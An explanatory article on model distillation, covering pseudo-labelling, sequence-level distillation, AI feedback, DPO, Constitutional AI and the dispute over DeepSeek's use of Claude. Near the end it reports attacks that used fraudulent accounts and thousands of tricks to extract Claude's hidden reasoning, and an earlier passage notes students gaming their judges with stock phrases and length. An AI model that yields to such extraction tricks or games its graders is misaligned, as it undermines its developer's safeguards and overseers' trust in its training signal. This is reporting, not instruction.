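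A confidence filter is weak against errors of this kind, because the teacher was confident about the 180 wrong labels that survive in the example. A model that trains on its own labels becomes more confident in them, so they pass the filter more easily in the next round. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this confirmation bias, and show that a network trained naively on its own pseudo-labels overfits to the wrong ones. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (2023) describes the same build-up of errors in matching entries that refer to the same thing in different databases.

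The problem gets worse as real labels become scarcer, according to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022). Mistakes early in training matter most, because the model makes more of them then and later learns from them. The paper supplies better labels from another source at the start. Arazo and colleagues instead put a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every training batch. They also blend pairs of images and their labels, which makes it harder for the network to memorise any single wrong label.

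Training the student from scratch can also help. In one of the Google experiments, a student that began as a copy of its teacher stayed at the teacher's 86.4%, while a student of the same design with fresh weights reached 86.9%.

A similar worry about language models is called model collapse. A model that trains repeatedly on its own text produces less and less varied text, and rare facts and styles disappear first. Lambert considers this worry largely outdated. He says collapse mostly happens when a single model trains on its own unfiltered output, and that developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teachers, and removing duplicates and poor answers. A student that learns from a stronger outside teacher is at even less risk because its own errors do not feed back into the labels, though it does inherit the teacher's errors.

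### From labels to sentences

A classifier chooses among a fixed list of labels, but a translation model can write any sentence. To apply distillation to whole sentences, Kim and Rush began with the cross-entropy between teacher and student over every possible translation t of a source sentence s:

L = −Σₜ q(t | s) log p(t | s)

Here q and p are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the complete sentence. Each is the product of that model's probabilities for the individual words. The sum has too many terms to compute, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ possible sentences of 20 words.

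Kim and Rush therefore replaced the whole distribution with one sentence, the best translation ŷ that they could find with the teacher. The loss becomes

L ≈ −log p(ŷ | s) = −Σⱼ log p(ŷⱼ | s, ŷ₁ … ŷⱼ₋₁)

which is the ordinary hard-label loss, one word at a time, with the teacher's translation in place of a human one. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (Zhou, Gu and Neubig, 2019), this appears as the limiting case of Hinton's method. If complete sentences are the classes and the temperature approaches zero, all the probability ends up on the most likely sentence.

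The simplest way to search for that sentence is greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step, but this can miss the most likely sentence. Suppose a teacher gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "A" 0.4, and that the most likely continuation has a probability of 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a sentence with a probability of 0.30, while the most likely sentence starting with "A" has a probability of 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial sentences at once, five in this case, and extends all of them before dropping the least likely. It usually finds a more likely sentence than greedy decoding does, though not always the most likely one.

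In the English–German experiment, a single sentence worked very well in place of the teacher's full distribution for a student with 84 million parameters, even though the teacher's greedy translation had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. The scores below are in BLEU points, on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU measures how many words and short runs of words a translation shares with human reference translations, and penalises translations that are too short. Because it only counts matches, it can give a lower score to a good translation that uses different words.

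| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 221 million parameters | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student, human translations only | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, with the teacher's word-level probabilities added | 15.4 (+0.7) | 17.7 (+0.1) |
| Student, teacher's sentences | 18.9 (+4.2) | 19.0 (+1.4) |

With greedy decoding, the student trained on the teacher's sentences did better than the teacher. It came within 0.6 points of the teacher's score with beam search while translating about ten times as many words per second.

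The two students also trained on different text. The word-level student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the words of human translations, and the other learned from the teacher's own translations. These figures therefore do not show that one sentence holds more information than a full set of probabilities. On a much smaller Thai–English task, training on the teacher's sentences gained more than training on its probabilities with greedy decoding (2.2 points against 1.2), but slightly less with beam search (0.7 against 0.9). A student that used both gained more than either.

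Kim and Rush also tried filtering. They had the teacher produce 35 candidate translations of each sentence and used the human reference only to pick the candidate closest to it. Fine-tuning the teacher itself on these selections from its own output raised its greedy score from 17.7 to 19.6.

### Why the teacher's sentences work

Kim and Rush suggest that a small student wastes capacity if it has to model every way a human might translate a sentence. A student trained on the teacher's sentences can concentrate on translations close to the teacher's most probable one. Consistent with this, that student assigned its own top translation 16.9% of the total probability on average, compared with 0.9% for a student trained on human translations. This also explains why the gain was so much larger with greedy decoding, since a top translation that stands out from the rest takes little searching to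 find.

The same student became worse at predicting human translations, even as its own translations improved. Its perplexity on the human translations rose from 8.2 to 22.7, which means the typical probability it gave to the next word fell from about one in 8 to one in 23.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much simpler a teacher's text is. They paired English sentences with translations into German, Spanish and French, trained a teacher on the mixture, and calculated the average uncertainty about the translation of each English word. It was 3.67 for the full mixture and 3.30 when they picked one of the three languages at random for each sentence. For the teacher's translations it was 2.64, lower than the 2.81 for the human Spanish translations alone. Their students write all the words of a sentence at the same time, so they easily mix up parts of different translations, and the weaker students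 did best with the simplest data.

The capacity explanation is less certain for ordinary students. Gordon and Duh (2019), in *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, reasoned that if a small student struggles with varied human translations, adding these back to the training data should hurt its performance. Their student had 1.4 million parameters and translated TED talks. It scored 25.85 BLEU when trained on human translations, 27.07 when trained on the teacher's, and 27.28 when trained on both. Gordon and Duh conclude that the teacher's sentences act as extra training examples that steer the student towards rules that generalise.

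They also trained a student as large as the teacher. It scored 30.38 when trained on the teacher's sentences alone, 31.75 on human translations alone, and 32.52 on both. The models and dataset were small, so the result may not carry over to large models. It does agree with the ImageNet experiments, in which a student outperformed a teacher of the same size by training on both real and model-made labels.

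### Distil-Whisper

A developer with white-box access does not have to choose between answers and probabilities. Whisper is OpenAI's speech recognition model, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio and released with its weights. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, used it to transcribe 21,170 hours of public recordings, then trained a smaller student with the loss

L = 0.8 L(KL) + 1.0 L(PL)

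where L(KL) is the divergence from Whisper's word-level probabilities and L(PL) is the hard-label loss on Whisper's transcripts. They also copied parts of the teacher directly. The student kept all 32 of the layers that process sound, which stayed fixed during training, but only the first and last of the 32 layers that write text.

Whisper sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. Gandhi and colleagues could check for this because the recordings came with human transcripts. They computed Whisper's word error rate on each recording, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the length of the human transcript, and discarded any recording where the rate exceeded 10%. This removed 45% of the data, but in shorter test runs it lowered the student's average error rate from 13.4% to 11.4%. Most of that improvement came from removing the worst transcripts, since a limit of 80% discarded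 only 6% of the data and still lowered the student's rate to 12.1%.

The student has 756 million parameters, about half of Whisper's 1,550 million, and runs 5.8 times as fast. On short recordings from collections it had not trained on, it got 10.1% of words wrong, against 9.1% for Whisper. On long recordings it did slightly better than Whisper, with 11.6% wrong against 11.7%, because it inserted fewer words that nobody had said. Both models processed the long recordings with a fast method that cuts the audio into overlapping pieces. With its original, slower method, Whisper got 10.4% wrong.

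The filter needs a human transcript for every recording, so a developer can use this recipe only on transcribed audio. *uDistil-Whisper* (2024) studies how to filter without transcripts, and cites an experiment in which a Whisper student beat its teacher on average across several Arabic dialects.

### Teaching a model to follow instructions

In 2022 and 2023, pseudo-labelling became a standard way to turn a base model into an assistant. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with suitable responses. People can write these pairs, but this is slow and expensive.

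Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write most of its own training examples. They began with a pool of 175 tasks written by hand. In each round, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and prompted it to write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and a response for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it wrote the label first and then an input to match, because otherwise its inputs tended to all have the same label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote sentences that had none.

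The program rejected an instruction if it was too similar to one already in the pool, or if it mentioned something the model could not handle, such as images. It also removed examples that had the same input but different responses. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and judged only 58% of the responses correct and acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with reference answers. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written data, scored 40.8. GPT-3's initial score was so low because it often wrote irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop. Most of the faulty examples were at least partly right or in the right format, which was enough to correct these problems.

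Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 as both teacher and student. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford used a stronger teacher from another company. They started from the same 175 tasks and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions and responses for less than $500, or under a cent per example. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, for three hours on eight processors, which cost less than $100.

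In a blind comparison on a varied set of requests, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and its teacher's 89 times. Five of the student authors did the judging, and the test covered only single requests. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, even compared with its teacher. They allowed only non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, but neither the terms nor the price had stopped them from collecting the data.

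### The recipe today

Developers still collect prompts, send them to a teacher, filter the answers, and fine-tune the student on those that remain. Lambert thinks model-written answers have largely replaced human ones in instruction data because, at scale, they are better than what most human writers produce. He dates the change to the arrival of models as strong as GPT-4, since earlier ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo were not reliable enough to write or check training data.

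The datasets have become much larger. By Lambert's figures, Alpaca's dataset had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, and Tülu 3's (2024) had about a million prompts and 500 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3 (2025), a dataset for training reasoning models, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average example grew from roughly 200 tokens in Alpaca to more than 8,000 in OpenThoughts 3, mainly because newer datasets include the teacher's reasoning traces.

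Prompts can come from existing collections, from users, or from a model that writes variations on a few examples, as in Self-Instruct. How a developer filters the answers depends on the task. For some tasks, a program can check the result. For example, it can compute the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 and reject every answer except 21, or run code against a set of tests. This checks only the final result, so an answer that reaches 21 by faulty reasoning is still accepted.

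Where no such check exists, the developer can ask the teacher the same question several times and keep the most common answer. The invented teacher from the first section gives the right answer, "21", with a probability of 0.839. If the developer asks it five times, "21" gets a majority about 97% of the time. Each label then costs five times as much.

Voting works only if the teacher's most likely answer is correct. Like the confidence filter, it removes occasional mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. If the teacher gave the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among five of its answers would be right only 32% of the time.

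### How this differs from classic distillation

In pseudo-labelling, the target at each position is a single token instead of the teacher's whole distribution. Training on sampled answers still moves the student towards that distribution on average, unless the developer keeps only the best answers. Such filtering can help. The invented teacher gets the question wrong 16% of the time, and a student that matched it exactly would too. If the student trains only on answers that passed a check, its target is "21" every time.

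The teacher and student can also have different tokenizers, because the developer receives ordinary text, which the student's tokenizer can divide in its own way without any loss. Lambert notes that distillation on token probabilities thrives inside a single company's family of models partly because it requires a shared tokenizer. A developer who trains on text can use any teacher, or mix answers from several.

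The method also doesn't need special software. Kim and Rush point out that once the teacher has written its answers, the remaining step is identical to normal training on a new dataset. Taori and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca with Hugging Face's standard training framework, which anyone could already download for free.

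## AI feedback: training on a model's judgements

In AI feedback, the student model writes the answers and the teacher model only judges them, so the student learns from the teacher without training on text the teacher wrote. The method is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's answers and the model then trains to write the kind they prefer. That usually takes tens of thousands of comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model make the comparisons about harmful content (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google then tested whether a model's comparisons work as well as people's (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2024).

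### From two answers to a reward

Suppose a developer prompts the student to explain how to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The student, which can already follow instructions, writes two answers. Both reach 21, but answer A explains each division and answer B only lists them. The developer then gives the judge a prompt containing the question, both answers and a principle such as "choose the answer that a beginner would find clearer", and asks it to answer A or B.

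After many thousands of such verdicts, the developer trains a preference model on them. This is often a copy of the student with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score, instead of a probability for every token. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

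Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Only the gap between them matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. If w is the label for answer A, which is 1 when the judge simply chose A and 0 when it chose B, the training loss is the cross-entropy

L = −w log P − (1 − w) log(1 − P)

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the student writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and training maximises the average of

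r(y) − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

where y is an answer, p is the student's current distribution over whole answers, p₀ is its distribution before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from p₀. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the student close to the kind of text on which the preference model is accurate. It also stops the student from writing the same high-scoring answer every time.

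The judge is needed only before reinforcement learning starts. A developer pays for each verdict once, then uses its own preference model to score all the later answers. Lee and colleagues note that even a very large judge is therefore not necessarily too expensive.

### Soft preference labels

Classic distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, and they are useful in AI feedback too. Both founding papers converted the log-probabilities that the judge gave to the two possible verdicts into a soft label, rather than using only its one-word verdict.

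Suppose the judge gives "A" a log-probability of −0.4 and "B" a log-probability of −1.1. The exponentials are 0.670 and 0.333, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.67 and 0.33. The best-fitting preference model therefore gives A a 67% chance of beating B, which requires a score gap of ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.7. This gap equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. A hard label would raise the target for A to 100%, which no finite score gap can reach.

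| Score gap, r_A − r_B | Loss with hard label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.044 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 1.993 |

The hard label keeps rewarding a larger gap even though the judge rated the two answers fairly close, whereas the soft label penalises anything beyond 0.7. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts with a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. They describe this comparison as a qualitative judgement of the resulting answers. Lee and colleagues also trained on soft labels, and note that training a preference model this way is a form of distillation.

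A customer of a closed model can sometimes get these labels. Where OpenAI's API still returns log-probabilities, it does so only for text written by OpenAI's own model, which is enough here because the judge writes the verdict itself. Otherwise, the customer can ask for the same verdict repeatedly and use the share of "A" answers, which in 100 tries would typically be within about five points of 67%. This costs 100 times as much, but it is feasible because there are only two possible verdicts.

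Log-probabilities are also less useful when the judge reasons before it decides. Bai and colleagues found that the judge had usually settled on one side by the end of its written reasoning, so the probability of the final "A" or "B" was close to 0% or 100%. Training on these labels made the student's answers more extreme. They got better results by limiting every label to between 40% and 60%, which caps the best-fitting score gap at about 0.4. A customer who sees only the word "A" can assign the 60% and 40% labels without the judge's probabilities, so a provider gains little by hiding them for this kind of verdict.

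Averaging several reasoned verdicts might recover a finer label, but the evidence is mixed. Bai and colleagues gained a little accuracy by averaging five verdicts, while Lee and colleagues found that averaging reduced their judge model's agreement with human judgements.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training a preference model and then running reinforcement learning is complicated, and it requires the student to keep writing new text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both steps. They started from a known result about the objective above, r(y) − β KL(p ‖ p₀). For any given scores, the distribution that maximises it is

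p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also be solved for the score:

r(y) = β log(p*(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on nothing but the student's own probabilities, now and before training. If the judge preferred A to B, it is

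L = −log σ(β log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β log(p(B)/p₀(B)))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) consists of minimising this loss over a fixed set of comparisons, with ordinary training and no separate preference model.

The smaller β is, the further a preference moves the student. Suppose the student was equally likely to write A and B before training, and A should score 0.7 higher than B. With β = 1, the trained student would be twice as likely to write A as B. With β = 0.1, it would be about 1,100 times as likely.

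The loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, giving more weight to pairs that the student currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the student's text could degenerate. In their tests, which used human comparisons and models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the longer pipeline at controlling sentiment, writing summaries and answering single requests. The same loss works with a model's verdicts. DPO's drawback is that the comparisons stay fixed while the student changes, so training gradually becomes off-policy.

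### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. An earlier Anthropic model, trained on human feedback, often evaded sensitive questions because the crowdworkers who compared its answers had rewarded evasiveness. Their method used 16 written principles, called the "constitution", and no human labels for harm.

The first stage resembles pseudo-labelling. A model trained only to be helpful answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Another model had written about three quarters of the prompts. The helpful model then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less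 harmful. For large models, asking for a rewrite without a criticism worked about as well.

In the second stage, this fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of the same prompts, and a base model judged which was less harmful according to one of 16 principles, again drawn at random. Bai and colleagues combined the 182,831 resulting comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so the system still depended on people for its helpfulness. They trained a preference model on both sets and used it in reinforcement learning. Using many principles made the preference model's scores more robust.

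Crowdworkers compared models of up to 52 billion parameters by chatting with two at a time and choosing the better reply. The researchers used 8,135 comparisons on harmlessness and 10,274 on helpfulness to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The model trained on AI feedback was significantly more harmless than both the fine-tuned model it started from and the models trained on human feedback, with little loss of helpfulness.

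The comparison with human feedback was not quite fair. The crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer a thoughtful reply over an evasive one when both were harmless, whereas those who supplied the earlier labels had chosen only the more harmless reply. Some of AI feedback's advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than a better judge. Even so, AI feedback makes instructions easier to improve, because a developer can rewrite a principle and collect new judgements without hiring anyone.

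### RLAIF

Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison. Their student was the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and their judge was the largest. They had the judge and people label the same pairs of answers, and used the same training for both sets of labels. The judge tended to favour an answer because of its position, so they had it compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the probabilities it gave each answer of being the better one. If answer A got 0.80 when it came first and 0.54 when it came second, its label would be 0.67.

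Human evaluators then ranked the students' answers. The baseline in this table is the student before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Wins for the first, summaries | Wins for the first, helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from a judge of the student's size against baseline | 68% | not tested |
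| Direct scoring by a judge of the student's size against baseline | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the table is statistically significant. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the one trained with human feedback and 64% from the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI judge's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

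In direct scoring, the judge replaces the preference model and rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities and then rescaled. If the judge gives a 6 a probability of 0.2, a 7 a probability of 0.5 and an 8 a probability of 0.3, the average is 7.1. Direct scoring avoids the loss of reliability that occurs when the student's answers drift away from those the preference model was trained on. But the developer must query the judge for every answer the student writes.

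In the helpful-dialogue test of direct scoring, the judge was the same model as the student before training, and the student still improved. So a model can sometimes recognise a better answer than the one it would usually write. Larger judges are more accurate. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences 78% of the time, a smaller one 74% and the smallest 63%. Earlier research found that two people agree on 73% to 77% of such pairs, but Lee and colleagues tested their judges only on pairs where the human annotator had been very confident, which makes the judges look better by comparison.

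### Rubrics

Lambert and Timbers describe how training recipes changed after these papers. In 2022 and 2023, the standard sequence was fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning. By 2024, open recipes used fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. In 2025, after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became the main part of the recipe. A program can supply the reward in mathematics or coding, but many tasks have no single right answer or involve a long series of actions.

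For these tasks, a developer can have a model grade each attempt against a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a set number of points. For example, a rubric for the question about 1071 and 462 might give 4 points for reaching 21, 3 for getting every division right, 2 for explaining why a remainder of zero ends the procedure, and 1 for saying what a greatest common divisor is. A student that does all the divisions correctly but reads off the wrong number gets at least 3 points, while one that guesses 7 with no working gets none. A program that checked only the final answer would give both zero.

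On an Interconnects podcast in 2026, Nathan Lambert said that the grader now goes over everything an agent did during an attempt and scores different parts, including the actions it took and whether it completed the task. Florian Brand added that the grader has to be fast enough not to hold up training, and that it should ideally be a fairly small model running on the same processors as the student or close to them.

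### What judgements can and cannot teach

The main advantage of feedback over written answers is that, like other on-policy training, it addresses the student's own mistakes. Suppose a student looks for any common divisor rather than the greatest one and answers 7 instead of 21. A judge will prefer an answer of 21, and training will make the reasoning that led to 7 less likely.

However, a hard verdict on two answers carries little information, at most one bit. At one bit each, the 182,831 verdicts in *Constitutional AI* would fit in a file of about 23 kilobytes, while the full probability distribution for a single token can take up 300 kilobytes. File size is a crude measure of information, since most of the probabilities in the distribution are close to zero. A ranking of eight answers can carry more than a single verdict, up to 15 bits, and a rubric with four pass-or-fail criteria can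 carry up to four.

Feedback also depends on the student already producing some good answers. If a student gets a question right 30% of the time, 42% of its answer pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. If it gets the question right 1% of the time, only 2% of pairs do, and in nearly all the others the judge chooses between two wrong answers. If the teacher wrote an answer instead, the student would have a right one to learn from.

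Judges also have weaknesses that a student can learn to exploit. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it began to respond too harshly to harmful requests or to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Lee and colleagues found that both human and AI feedback made answers longer, and length can sway evaluators. The trained students still beat the baseline after a correction for length.

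### How much the judge adds

In 2023, many developers of open models had GPT-3.5 write the answers for fine-tuning, then had the stronger GPT-4 judge the fine-tuned model's own answers. The second step seemed to help a great deal. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the fine-tuning answers too.

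They took prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 46,000 single-turn conversations with GPT-3.5, and used them to train several base models, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek. In the feedback version, they fine-tuned the student on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's judgements of pairs of answers to the other 90%. Each pair contained one answer from the student and one from GPT-3.5, because this worked better than two from the student. To test each student, they had GPT-4 compare its answers to 805 new requests with those of an older OpenAI model.

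The feedback step raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most students, compared with fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the initial answers and judged the pairs, feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. Most of the apparent gain from feedback came from the judge being a stronger model than the one that wrote the initial answers.

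Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback clearly beats fine-tuning only if the judge is considerably stronger than the model that wrote the answers and the base model is strong enough to benefit. They tested the second condition by swapping the comparison data of two student models. The base model affected the win rate far more than whose answers were in the data. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% after training on pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

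A simulated choice among 100 actions illustrates the likely cause. The teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile of quality, and the student around the 40th. Even with 500,000 perfectly judged pairs, the student improves but remains worse than a student that imitates the teacher, because the pairs contain too few good actions to reinforce. Feedback could work better than imitation if the student sometimes picked actions better than the teacher's.

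The test has limits. GPT-4 both gave the verdicts used in training and evaluated the students. This should have favoured students trained on its verdicts, but GPT-4 may also have favoured students that wrote in its style. Nearly all the results come from DPO, in which the student doesn't generate new text during training. In a smaller experiment with standard reinforcement learning, feedback added only 3.4 points, against 14.4 with DPO, though Sharma and colleagues suspect that their limited computing budget explains the smaller gain. They also leave open the possibility that feedback is better suited to goals such as safety. In *Constitutional AI*, reinforcement learning made the model significantly more harmless even though it had already been fine-tuned on a comparable model's rewritten answers.

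Later work suggests that feedback can improve a student even when the same teacher supplies both the answers and the feedback. In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions, then trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning. Students trained this way consistently did better than those that were only fine-tuned, and could surpass their teachers.

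However, they used the teacher's answers instead of its verdicts, because they consider models unreliable judges of their own answers. They had the teacher answer each question several times, took an answer as correct if it made up more than 70% of the total, and marked the student's attempts against it. The reward model also learned to rank the teacher's correct answers above the student's correct ones, so it is partly a discriminator, a model that distinguishes one writer's text from another's. The gain therefore came from a mixture of pseudo-labels and practice. The questions had definite final answers, whereas Sharma and colleagues studied open-ended requests, so the two results are compatible.

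### Claude as a grader

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese company DeepSeek and two others of using fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek; the other two had made far more requests. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's exchanges asked Claude to grade answers against rubrics, which made it "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Others asked it to reason through various tasks or to rewrite politically sensitive questions as safe ones. Anthropic did not say how many were for grading.

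In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects the same month, Nathan Lambert replied that 150,000 samples is barely a substantial experiment in language model training. He thought it extremely unlikely that Claude had graded answers live during a reinforcement learning run, because the requests were spread so widely across accounts. He expected the samples to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

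In July 2026, the technology writer Ben Thompson published *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Willison, 2026). According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Thompson claimed that distillation now takes place during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Lambert disagreed. He called graders in reinforcement learning "messy", doubted that they would give a large improvement, and argued that Chinese companies could not afford to use a model like Claude Fable as a grader. On the Interconnects podcast, he added that a large run involves millions of attempts, and recalled a figure of 20 to 40 million for one by Thinking Machines Lab. The strongest models are also slow, and a developer's own specialised grader might do just as well.

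The arithmetic supports his point about live grading. Even if each of the 150,000 exchanges had graded one attempt, they would have covered less than 1% of a run of 20 million attempts. At a hypothetical price of ten cents per verdict, 150,000 verdicts would cost $15,000, and 20 to 40 million would cost $2 million to $4 million.

But a developer can benefit from a judge without live grading. Bai and colleagues trained their preference model on 182,831 AI comparisons, not many more than the exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. With a similar number of verdicts from Claude, a developer could train its own grader and then use it on millions of attempts without sending Claude another request. Lambert suggests something like this when he says the samples probably served to initialise an internal model or run a small training experiment. The low volume therefore makes a large effect unlikely,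 but the samples could still have been useful. However, a grader for long agent tasks may need more data than one for harmful chat replies, and it would become less reliable as the student changed.

Neither side has shown what DeepSeek did with the verdicts. Anthropic could see the requests but not the training that followed, and Lambert is inferring from typical costs and volumes. His stronger argument, made in Interconnects, is that most of the cost of reinforcement learning is the computing power used to generate the student's own attempts, which another model cannot write for it. A company that gets good verdicts from Claude therefore still has to pay for nearly all of the training run.

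## Three views on whether capabilities can be kept private

The dispute over DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader is part of a larger one about whether a company can sell access to a model and still keep rivals from acquiring its capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI act as though a company can, if it withholds the most useful part of what the model writes. Some people think answers and verdicts are enough to copy a model, so a company that sells access to them also gives away the model's capabilities. Nathan Lambert and others argue that copying matters less than either side supposes, because most of a strong model's ability comes from work each developer must do for itself.

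### Sell the answers, withhold the reasoning

A customer who asks a model to fix a bug wants working code and doesn't need to read about the three repairs the model may have tried and abandoned first. A student model could learn a lot from those failed attempts, such as how to notice that a repair is going wrong and what to try next. If the text that rivals most want to train on differs from the text that customers pay for, a company can keep the former private and still sell its model's answers.

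OpenAI calls reasoning traces especially valuable training data in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, it says that extracting this reasoning can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, also describes reasoning traces as a prime target in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

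OpenAI also tested the idea by training two copies of one student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what a user sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both copies could use the most computing power tested, and it fell behind when they had less. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit how much cyberattack capability passes to a student.

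The behaviour of companies that copy models is perhaps better evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a developer that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, and the developer built a larger operation on the few that worked. It would have had little reason to do this if Claude's ordinary answers were just as good. Even Lambert, who doubts that copying matters much overall, thinks data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

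### Whatever can be queried can be copied

In *What I learned this week* (April 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of capturing a leading model's capabilities from its output. He assumes this would take a trillion tokens, though he admits he has no idea whether that number is right. At $25 per million tokens, the price he gives for Claude Opus 4.6, the bill would be $25 million, very little compared with the cost of developing such a model.

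Patel doubts that hiding the reasoning changes much. A customer can tell the model to skip its hidden thinking and work through the problem in the visible answer. A rival can also have its own student model write the missing reasoning, and reward the student whenever that reasoning leads to the teacher's answer. This costs more but doesn't require the hidden text. Most important, in his view, much of the value of current models comes from using tools, and when a model edits files and runs commands on a customer's computer, the customer can record every step.

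He also describes a kind of copying that needs no special prompts. A company sells a coding product that runs on another company's model. A user goes back and forth with the model ten or more times before the code is right. The company selling the product can then train its own model to produce that final version directly, and penalise the kinds of drafts that users rejected. Because the training signal includes the user's corrections, its model could end up better at the task than the one it learned from.

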